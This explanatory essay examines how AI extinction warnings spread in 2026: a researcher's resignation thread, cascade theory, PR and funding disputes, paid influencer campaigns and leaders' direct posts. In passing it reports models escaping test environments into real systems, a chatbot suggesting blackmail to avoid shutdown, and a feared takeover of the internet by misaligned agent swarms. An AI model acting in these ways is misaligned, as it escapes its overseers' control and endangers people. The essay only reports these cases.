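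Coxon told Wired that the response to his warning was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping from test environments, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had escaped into real computer systems. Two days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for extreme caution. An editor who might have passed over Coxon's resignation in February could cover it in September as part of a continuing story. Lichtenberg adds that the public was already uneasy, citing growing opposition to data centres. But that opposition is partly about electricity bills, and it is not obvious that people worried about their bills are readier to believe AI could cause extinction.

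The two posts also spread differently. Coxon's first post had about 169 times as many views as Sharma's letter but only about 33 times as many reposts (164,000 against 5,000), so Sharma's readers reposted about five times as often per view. Perhaps accounts with larger followings shared Coxon's post, or X's ranking software showed it to many people whose contacts had not shared it. Outsiders cannot tell which. Either way, the difference in views overstates the difference in how many people chose to pass the warning on.

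Four cases are too few to show how much each of at least five possible causes contributed, and Coxon had all of them in his favour at once. The comparison does weaken any explanation based on the seniority of the person warning, and it suggests that having worked at a leading AI company is not enough to make a warning news either.

### Availability cascades and information cascades

Lichtenberg also considers an explanation that does not depend on the merits of the warning. This is the availability cascade, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named. It works roughly as follows:

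1. Someone voices a fear in public.
2. Listeners who cannot check it take the fact that others believe it as evidence, and some repeat it.
3. Repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind, and people tend to judge a danger more likely when examples come to mind easily.
4. Some doubters keep quiet, because disagreeing may make them look callous or ill-informed, so agreement seems wider than it is.
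5. Reporters and politicians respond to the apparent concern, and their responses become further repetitions.

The second step can lead even people who reason well to agree unanimously. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has one private clue that is right 70% of the time. People speak in turn, and each hears the earlier opinions but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue.

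Ana's clue points to "true", and she says so. Ben's clue also points to "true", and he agrees. Carla's clue points to "false", but she can work out that Ana and Ben both saw clues for "true". One of those cancels hers, which leaves a single clue for "true", so she puts the probability at 70% and agrees. Dev, who speaks fourth, realises that Carla would have agreed whatever her clue was. He learns nothing from her and is in the same position she was in, so he agrees too, and so does everyone after him.

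After a thousand people have spoken, everyone in the room agrees, but their agreement rests only on Ana's and Ben's clues. The probability that the claim is true is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. If all thousand had written down their clues privately, around 700 of the clues would have been right, and counting them would almost certainly have given the correct answer. In the other 16% of cases, the first clues mislead and a thousand people agree on something false, which an outside observer can't distinguish from a thousand people agreeing on something true.

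That is why neither kind of cascade shows whether Coxon is right. Lichtenberg points out that an availability cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The 169 million views are not evidence for extinction risk, and finding that a cascade produced them would not be evidence against it. It is also uncertain how far a cascade took place. View counts don't show whether people believed Coxon or kept quiet about their doubts, and many people disagreed publicly.

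Hubinger and Marks work at Anthropic, so their replies differ from those of strangers copying a crowd. paddo quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the episode a preference cascade, in which people voice an opinion they already hold once they see others do so. If he is right, each new voice adds information, but only about what insiders think. The replies are good evidence for Coxon's first claim, although that claim was not a secret. Weeks earlier, Coxon, Pachocki and Amodei had joined more than 1,000 AI researchers in asking governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development.

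The replies are much weaker evidence for Coxon's second claim. People at one company read and discuss the same documents, so ten worried researchers may hold fewer than ten independent opinions. Worried people are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, as Coxon did. But employees see models before the public does, so Axios thinks it would be reckless to ignore them, even though it calls their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

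### The dispute over public relations

Kuran and Sunstein also used the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who deliberately try to set off a cascade. Within a week, critics were accusing Coxon of something close to that.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) concluded in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon's resignation was part of an orchestrated media strategy. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears were sincere but denied that he was an ordinary programmer frightened by his own work. He linked Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into reducing AI risk. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that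 is one of the movement's main funders.

Goertzel's evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second. If the records are right, Coxon was worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, and coverage that presented him as a sudden convert misled people. But a scholarship in 2022 does not show that anyone planned a thread in 2026, and Goertzel himself describes the exact sum as online gossip. He also cites the movement's advice to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within, but that is career advice and has little to do with the press.

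A more specific accusation came on 24 September from Pirate Wires, an American publication that covers technology and politics. The forum user SmokingJoe (2026) copied Pirate Wires' post announcing its findings in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. Unnamed sources told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of stopping the development of superintelligence, for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation.

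Both accounts could be accurate. Coxon may have acted alone on 8 September and accepted help a day or two later, when newsrooms were pursuing him. The claim about Soares, which comes from a single anonymous source, is harder to reconcile with his denial because it implies that the firm knew the date in advance.

Other critics suspected that the thread was an industry marketing ploy. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has long argued that companies such as Anthropic exaggerate the danger to raise money and win favorable rules. The two theories are hard to reconcile, because in one Coxon is promoting Anthropic and in the other he is working for people who want to slow it down. Coxon answered the marketing theory by pointing to the shares he had given up. That does not address the claim about a campaign, because a campaigner might give up shares too.

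paddo, who wrote before the Pirate Wires report, saw nothing unusual in the embargo. Anyone leaving a company with a message to deliver would arrange one, he argued, and company leaders coordinate their own announcements. He thought the claims about funding thin, though he noted that nobody had answered them. His main point was that planning by Coxon's allies would not touch the replies from people still working at the AI companies. That is fair as far as it goes. An agency can put a guest on a programme, but it has much less control over whether the guest's former colleagues agree with him. Nor had the movement's money and advice, which go back years, given Leike or Sharma anything like the same audience.

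Public relations staff routinely supply reporters with stories, so their involvement would not make this case exceptional. The important questions are whether the audience knew about it and when it began. If the agency arranged interviews before 8 September, there was a plan that Coxon did not disclose. If it arranged them on the 10th, it was handling press requests about a post that already had 150 million views.

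## Who makes AI risk content for platforms, and who pays for it?

Publicists may have helped Coxon for a few days, but other people make videos about AI risk as a regular job. Some run channels that cover little else. Others are popular creators who cover it for an episode or two, sometimes because a campaign group has paid them. The money comes from donors, advertisers and lobby groups, and viewers often can't tell which.

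### Specialist channels

Robert Miles has explained AI safety research on YouTube for about ten years. When Marcus Abramovitch asked around 50 people about their favourite AI safety creators, every one of them mentioned Miles first. Three people told him they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. The answers show Miles's standing among people who already follow the subject, and they surprised Abramovitch because Miles's view counts are not especially high.

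Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared what such channels cost and how much people watch them. They wanted donors to be able to judge AI safety videos in a similar way to how GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates how much good a dollar does in global health. They support the cause themselves, but they published their spreadsheet and invited corrections. Most of the costs below come from their work and include a value for unpaid time.

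| Channel | What it makes | Audience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Miles | Explanations of research by one presenter | About 31.6 million minutes watched (estimate) | About $1 million over ten years (estimate) |
| Rational Animations | Animated films | The most views in the comparison | About $4.4 million |
| AI in Context | Documentary-style stories with a presenter | 8.9 million views for its first film by the end of 2025 | About $126,000 for that film |
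| Species | AI news and disaster scenarios | More than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026 | About $200,000, half of it the maker's time |
| Cognitive Revolution | Interview podcast | Stronger in audio than on YouTube, according to its host | About $750,000 over two years, before $500,000 in revenue |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Rational Animations confirmed its total, after Abramovitch and Chen had found only about $3.2 million in public grant records. For Miles, they extrapolated from the roughly $300,000 he received over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, and assumed the same yearly cost for a decade.

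A few donors fund much of this work. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement. Rational Animations received $2.8 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), so critics of the movement suspect that its warnings serve Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supports the warnings, worries instead that many in the movement are too close to the AI companies to propose anything that would hurt them.

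The Inquirer's article is a Washington Post report, and the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed.

### Popular creators and their sponsors

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI, as it explains in *Superintelligent AI*. The videos on its own YouTube channel from 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. It reached far more people by paying creators with existing audiences. One collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of SciShow, a science programme run by the YouTuber Hank Green, drew 1.8 million.

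Sponsorship gave ControlAI access to Green's audience but did not secure his agreement. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone, although he took the argument seriously. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. AI safety groups have also approached, among others, the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, and Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on TikTok about using AI.

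Advocates are also training creators. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks in early 2026 and required that 60% of their posts concern AI's effects on society. The fellows included former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work to an audience that is about 70% women, many of them from the African diaspora. Few of her followers would otherwise hear from people in AI safety.

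The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, runs a Digital Media Accelerator for creators who raise awareness of AI. The program had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Over a year, that would pay for nine or ten films at the cost of AI in Context's first.

This spending is a change of strategy for donors, who had concentrated on universities, think tanks and officials for about a decade. The public remained largely unmoved, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety. Seismic found that people worried less about AI threatening human existence than about it taking jobs and damaging relationships. Seismic has an interest in showing that the movement needs marketing, but Oganah's experience with her own followers fits this finding.

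General podcasters are harder to classify. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, whose interview show reaches influential people in technology. Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes concerned AI safety and nobody in the informal survey had named him. Their figures therefore omit the audience that hears about AI risk from Patel.

### What ranking and advertising reward

YouTube's payments to creators depend on viewers clicking on a video and staying, so the title and opening affect income. Drew Spartz, who runs Species, told the Frame fellows about a video he had made on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to draw 10 million views. It might have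 become popular anyway, and Spartz was telling the story to teach a technique, but he had a clear financial reason to prefer the second title.

He has since moved from reporting on AI companies to telling stories about how superhuman AI might take over. AI in Context's first film similarly dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. After release, it kept changing the title and thumbnail, using a YouTube tool that shows viewers different versions and compares their responses.

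Its next film was about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler. The same team made the film in a similar style for slightly more money.

| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Views by the end of 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Minutes watched per dollar | About 525 | About 144 |

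The first film had been out three months longer, but interest in both had mostly faded by then. People watched a larger share of the second film, 35% against 29%, so quality alone does not explain the difference. The *AI 2027* film drew a larger share of its viewers from links outside YouTube, which suggests people were more inclined to share it. A donor who pays for one film is taking a gamble. Here, a speculative story about the future did better than an account of something that had happened.

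Advertising can also make a creator less dependent on donors. Cognitive Revolution covered about two-thirds of its costs with sponsorship and YouTube income. In Abramovitch and Chen's comparison, the best value came from Cognitive Revolution and Species, which both earn money from their content. Well-made videos of five to thirty minutes also did well, while long podcasts and very short clips did worse.

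That result comes partly from the method. Abramovitch and Chen subtract revenue from costs, so Cognitive Revolution counts as having cost $250,000 instead of $750,000, which triples its score. This is arguably reasonable, since donors need to give less to a channel that earns money. But the videos that earn the most are the ones viewers and advertisers like, which may not be the ones that explain AI risk best.

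### Minutes watched per dollar

The measure itself is simple:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the total minutes that people spent watching. The other terms are weights that the evaluator chooses:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random member of the human population counts as 1, and someone with more influence or resources counts for more. Most values should fall between 1 and 10.
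- Qf is fidelity, or how well the video gets an important message across. The average Robert Miles video counts as 1. If an evaluator would swap two minutes of another video for one of his, that video scores 0.5.
- Qm is how closely the message matches the one the evaluator wants to spread. It runs from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

A commenter on their post calculated an example without the weights. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligence, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 minutes watching. The commenter used the $20,000 prize the film had won from FLI as its cost, which gives about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

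Every part of the calculation except the views and the length is a guess. Shepherd may have spent less than $10,000 in cash, which would more than double the result, but valuing her time fairly might reduce it well below 228.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, they estimated that paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar, while promoting a video on YouTube or running a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8. These figures leave out the cost of making the video.

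The channels look much better than advertising, but much of their lead comes from the weights. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that people watched Miles's videos for about 32 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12, which raises his score to about 380. Without that weight, his advantage over a YouTube advertisement falls from nearly fiftyfold to about fourfold. They set the weight that high partly because so many people in the survey named him, although he had been working on the subject longer than almost anyone.

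The weights are also subjective. One creator in the ranking, who posts long interviews on YouTube and clips on TikTok, had received a combined weight of 0.2 for his YouTube channel, but he put it at 2.7 himself. Applied to the film *Writing Doom*, these weights would give 46 and 616 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, respectively.

The creator also found errors in the data. The ranking gave his short videos 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He calculated 389, saying that the ranking's figure for minutes watched was wrong by a factor of ten and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch welcomed corrections to the data but defended the cost figure, because he had counted weeks of unpaid work as a cost for every creator. The creator also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the FLI podcast were for FLI's whole YouTube channel, and that the podcast had closer to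 1 million. He doubted the assumption that people watch a third of a podcast, since viewers of his own most popular ones watched 12% on average.

### Minutes watched are not beliefs changed

The more basic objection is that watching a video is not the goal. The same creator argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that donors who want people to act should multiply views by the share of viewers who act afterwards.

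His main example was Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel. In May 2025 it released a video urging viewers to email their political representatives using a ControlAI tool, which takes about 17 seconds. The video led to at least 2,000 emails from no more than 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails. The Siliconversations video focused almost entirely on sending the email, which probably explains most of the difference.

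Ranking the two videos by viewer-minutes would reverse their order. Emails are also a narrow test. Someone who spends 17 seconds on an email may already have been worried about AI, and a video that first interests a student in the subject might lead to a career in it years later. Abramovitch thought longer videos were more likely to lead to action, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a clip of under a minute.

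Another critic, Michael Dickens, argued that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. If he is right, the formula overstates the value of long videos and loyal fans. It overstates value even more if the same people subscribe to several AI safety channels, as the creator believes they do, because five videos about *AI 2027* may then reach roughly the same audience.

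Neither ranking compared viewers with similar people who had not watched, so neither could reliably show whether a video changed beliefs. 80,000 Hours had not settled on a measure of its own, and thought an hour of video might be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website.

### Campaigns for tighter rules

Funding a channel leaves its maker to decide what to say, at least in principle. Political campaigns more often pay for a particular message.

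The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched Protect What's Human, a campaign for AI regulation, in February 2026. Hardin (2026), FLI's press contact, wrote in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The announcement does not show how much FLI went on to spend.

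The campaign rarely mentions extinction. Its advertisements praise the hands of people who build, teach and care for others, and its launch statement quoted Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. These messages concern jobs and present harms, which the public ranks above extinction. An organisation that worries mainly about losing control of advanced AI can therefore raise support for regulation without persuading anyone that it could happen.

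Huxiu's Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026) describes how the campaign found people to speak for it. A public relations firm called People First ran a page recruiting builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, regardless of how many followers they had. Creators were to follow a common outline, revise their videos if asked, and be paid within 10 to 15 working days.

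Huxiu argues that wealthy interests on both sides manufacture public anxiety, so it had reason to stress the money. Its article's summary describes FLI's $8 million limit as money already invested, although the body correctly calls it a maximum. Huxiu also reports $1.2 million of advertising in North Carolina. In its announcement, FLI promised only an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state, which is consistent with that figure but does not confirm it.

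The rates for ordinary people can be very low. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. It also mentions a similar campaign for tighter regulation of AI. At $30 a post, $3,000 buys 100 videos that each look like one person's opinion.

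According to Huxiu, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying organisation had offered her a large sum to warn that AI would destroy humanity, without disclosing who was behind it. The script was ready and specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look, but she refused the offer.

Hossenfelder did not name the organisation, so nobody can check the offer or link it to a particular funder. She also earns money from views, and a story about a secret offer attracts them. But she said people were paying for optimistic videos too, and someone trying to discredit only the AI safety movement would have had less reason to mention that.

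Her video appeared three days before Coxon's thread. Huxiu reports that Musk, as part of that month's backlash against warnings about AI, dismissed the thread as a "psyop", or psychological operation.

### Campaigns against them

Build American AI is a nonprofit on the other side of the debate. It paid creators to promote American AI and to present Chinese progress as a threat to jobs, privacy and security, according to International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Huxiu reports a price of $5,000 a video for TikTok creators with medium-sized followings. Both articles rely on an investigation by the technology magazine WIRED, so they do not confirm each other.

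The nonprofit has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Huxiu reports that Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million in donations and pledges and had $51 million in cash in April 2026. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Washington Post described the super PACs opposing the AI safety movement as backed by OpenAI, among others, but OpenAI told WIRED it had no organisational link to Leading the Future and had given it no company money.

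If the figures are right, the super PAC had more than six times as much cash in April as the most FLI said its campaign might spend. This does not clearly show which side spends more on content, because super PACs spend heavily on candidates and FLI is only one of several groups that pay for AI safety content.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) describes a less visible operation, in which more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to link to a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Philip Dowdell counted at least two dozen AI-related campaigns over more than a year, the latest ending on 10 November 2026. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", or supported selling Nvidia's AI chips to China. Only three of the articles urged caution about AI.

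Dowdell traced the links to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm, in the following way:

1. The influencer posts a shortened link to an article.
2. The link passes for an instant through another address, mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. The reader arrives at the article, often through a web address that includes the words "urban_legend".
4. Urban Legend can then count the clicks, sign-ups or donations that each influencer produced.

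The firm's terms from December 2023 promised creators a fee for each of these results. One influencer who had shared more than 100 such links also invited followers to sign up with Urban Legend as paid influencers.

This is strong evidence that the links belong to Urban Legend, and fairly good evidence that the influencers earned money from them. It does not show who paid Urban Legend, which declined to comment. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, and others promoted articles by a senior adviser at Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, but this does not prove that Nvidia or the group commissioned them. Urban Legend has clients on many subjects, and most of the more than 8,000 posts Dowdell found were unrelated to AI.

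Model Republic has its own interest here, since its social media links lead to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. But Dowdell set out his method and published his data, so other people can test the links. His method finds only campaigns that track clicks, so it would miss a creator who reads a script on TikTok for a flat fee. We can therefore learn little from the 80 accounts about which side pays more people.

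An earlier investigation had weaker evidence. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted similar messages against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress more oversight of chip exports. Model Republic noted that the posts began on 15 January 2026, a day after President Trump approved the sale of a powerful Nvidia chip to China. The similar wording suggests a shared source, but people who agree politically also copy one another without being paid.

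The other side makes the same accusation. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that Humans First, which presents itself as a popular movement on the right, was created by effective altruists. ("Astroturf" is a fake grassroots campaign.) The Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, the Innovation Council Action adviser whose articles appeared in the Urban Legend campaigns.

### Disclosure rules

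In the United States, the rules for disclosing payment depend on what the post promotes. The Federal Trade Commission expects anyone who endorses a product for money to disclose the payment clearly. This rule covers creators whom OpenAI pays to promote its chatbot, as described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*. It generally does not cover creators who are paid to praise or attack an AI bill, because a bill is not a product.

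No federal rule makes creators disclose payment for political support on social media, and only a few states have such a rule, according to a New York Times investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) republished. Some creators said that campaigns had asked them to hide the payments. A viewer could look for these payments in a candidate's financial reports, but campaigns often pay through intermediaries. Payments for posts about an AI bill are even harder to find, because they may involve no candidate and a nonprofit such as Build American AI does not have to publish the names of its donors.

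Even where rules exist, enforcement is light. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) reports that California's campaign finance regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers paid by Tom Steyer's campaign for governor and closed the case without fines. TikTok bans political advertising, but the Mozilla Foundation found influencers there with clear financial ties to political groups posting those groups' messages.

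Many creators seem willing to hide that they are being paid. *Pay to Say* (NewsGuard, 2026) reports that 35% of TikTok influencers in a sting before the November 2026 elections agreed to promote candidates for money without disclosing it. NewsGuard sells ratings of how reliable news sources are, so it benefits from concern about unreliable ones. Creators might also be more or less careful about AI than about candidates. Most posts in the campaigns Dowdell examined gave no sign that anyone had paid for them, though one was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

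Finding out that a video was paid for can depend on its creator deciding to admit it. One of the people Bensinger and Thompson identified had appeared on TikTok as Drew, a young man near Dallas struggling with grocery bills, and nearly 3 million people saw one of his videos in May 2026. In late June he posted another video, which he later deleted, admitting that he had been paid for all of it and did not live in Texas.

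## What changes when politicians and company leaders publish directly to the public?

Campaign groups have to pay to reach a creator's followers, but senators and chief executives often have followers of their own and can publish to them without an editor's approval. They choose the subject, wording and timing, and can leave out anything awkward. Reporters then cover the post because someone important wrote it, so it also reaches people who don't follow the speaker or use the platform. Editors can still ignore the post or add context, but only after the speaker has framed the issue.

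As early as 2012, a group of journalists acknowledged using Twitter to find stories and get quotes from politicians, according to *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020). The paper also cites research in which the number of retweets Donald Trump received often predicted how many news stories followed, though it notes some disagreement about this. *Stylistic variation on the Donald Trump Twitter account*, a linguistic study, concludes that a selection of his most controversial tweets often drove the news during the 2016 campaign.

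### Did Trump's tweets push other news aside?

A politician who can start a news story may also be able to push another out of the news. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested this on special prosecutor Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links between Russian officials and Trump's campaign. They suspected that Trump responded to damaging coverage by tweeting about other things, and that the coverage then shrank.

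The study covered the 731 days from Trump's inauguration in January 2017. For each day, the researchers counted the New York Times articles and ABC evening news headlines that contained "Russia" or "Mueller". They also searched Trump's tweets for the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration", which stood for subjects he liked to talk about. They then estimated how the counts moved together, after allowing for long-term trends, differences between weeks and each count's dependence on its values over the preceding days.

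| Estimated link | The New York Times | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Extra mentions of Trump's subjects on the same day, for each extra news item on Russia or Mueller | 0.012 | 0.213 |
| Change in the next day's items on Russia or Mueller, for each extra mention | −0.403 | −0.038 |

These numbers are small. If the Times ran 20 more articles than usual on Russia or Mueller, Trump would have mentioned his subjects an extra 0.24 times that day (20 × 0.012), and the paper would have run about 0.1 fewer such articles the next day (0.24 × 0.403). Even if both links were causal, his reaction would have removed about one article for every 200 that provoked it. The same calculation for ABC gives fewer than one headline in 100. His tweeting as a whole could have mattered more, since ten mentions in a day, whatever prompted them, were associated with four fewer Times articles the next day.

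The evidence that coverage prompted tweets is also firmer than the evidence that tweets reduced coverage. If tweets and later coverage were unrelated, chance would produce a link at least as strong as the one in the table about 5.2% of the time for each outlet, just above the usual 5% cutoff. That figure was 1.6% when Lewandowsky and colleagues averaged the two outlets, but it stayed above 5% every time they estimated both steps together and used today's tweets to predict tomorrow's coverage.

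As a check, the researchers repeated the test with Brexit, which was often in the news but posed no threat to Trump, and found no significant link in either direction. This check is weaker than it seems. For the same newspaper, the estimated effect of Brexit coverage on Trump's tweets was more than twice that of Mueller coverage (0.028 against 0.012), but so imprecise that the true value could have been zero. The researchers could not show that the two estimates differed.

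A wider and more convincing check covered all 1,485 pairs of words that Trump used often. Some pairs became more common on days of heavy Mueller coverage, and their use was followed by a fall in that coverage. This pattern was about 40 times as common for Mueller as for five other topics, including skiing and gardening.

The researchers concede that a hidden common cause could still explain the pattern. Strong employment figures, for example, could both prompt Trump to tweet about jobs and leave less room for Mueller in the next day's paper because it was covering the economy. They also could not tell whether Trump meant to distract anyone. They studied one president, one newspaper and one television programme, and American journalists have always paid close attention to what presidents say, which a senator or a company leader can't count on.

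### What politicians said about AI

Coxon's thread in September 2026 prompted statements from American lawmakers. IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese news report, collects several of them. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote on X that Washington needed to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, used X to ask the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. The report gives no view counts for either post. Members of Congress can make news without a large audience on X because their office makes their opinions newsworthy.

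On the television talk show The View, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, raised the idea of a law on AI's catastrophic risks. Those risks include an engineered disease or an attack on the power grid, so a viewer can support such a law without believing that AI will end humanity. President Trump, responding to the same warning, rejected the fear of extinction and said he worried about losing the AI race, which points towards building faster rather than regulating.

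Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has made extinction central to his message. According to the Associated Press, he agreed with Coxon's concerns the day after the thread and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had also emphasised extinction that spring, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new data centres. *AI populism's safety problem*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares how the two presented their joint bill. Sanders talked at length about risks to human survival, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

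The two politicians gave their followers different reasons to support the same proposal. A newspaper article would normally include both, but someone who follows only Ocasio-Cortez could think the bill was about electricity prices. One reader of the newsletter commented that Sanders is well placed to join the two concerns, because people do not suspect him of hyping technology companies' products when he talks about extinction. The commenter was guessing about Sanders's audience, but did identify an advantage he has over Amodei, whose warnings can sound like advertising.

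David Sacks, Trump's adviser, pushed the opposite message through several outlets within a few days. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the reaction to the warnings was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported his argument that companies need no permission from Washington to slow down. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that on 16 September he suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Pirate Wires published its claims about a public relations firm eight days later.

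Bolt's headline on the conservative site Townhall states Sacks's view as fact, while the headline in the Washington Examiner, also conservative, attributes the view to him. The CBS headline also attributes it to him but still leads with his main point, that safety is the developers' job. Sacks kept control of the framing even when he sat down with a reporter.

Reporters chose these statements to quote, so they are weak evidence of what members of Congress usually post about AI. Barberá and colleagues' method, applied to posts about AI, would be a good way to find out. It would also show whether Sanders stresses extinction more than other members do, or whether reporters are just more likely to quote him.

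### Amodei's essays

Reporters treat posts by leaders of the biggest AI companies much as they treat politicians' posts, because the companies are newsworthy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes long essays on his own website but still involves the press. He gave reporters a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI before publishing it in January 2026, as Axios disclosed in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Axios had an article ready. Coxon's exclusive with The Wall Street Journal later followed the same pattern.

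On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He began with the benefits, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He then gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

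He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once, and he asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

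The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) was online by shortly after noon in New York that day. It presented the essay as a response to "mounting worries" and mentioned Coxon in its second paragraph. By the evening, coverage focused on rivals' agreement. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who promised to adopt the evaluators, and Elon Musk, who wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted on X that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

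Four company leaders had therefore published most of the article's raw material themselves. The newspaper contributed its own doubts, asking whether competition authorities would let rivals slow down together, how investors would react, and how far the companies would really go. Those are good questions, but the newspaper put them to its readers and not to Amodei.

In spring 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a reported price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Transformer reported that the show's staff would answer to the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane and help with the company's communications, which raised doubts about promises that the show would stay editorially independent. Viewers still see hosts interviewing guests, so the lack of an independent editor is harder to notice than on a chief executive's personal website.

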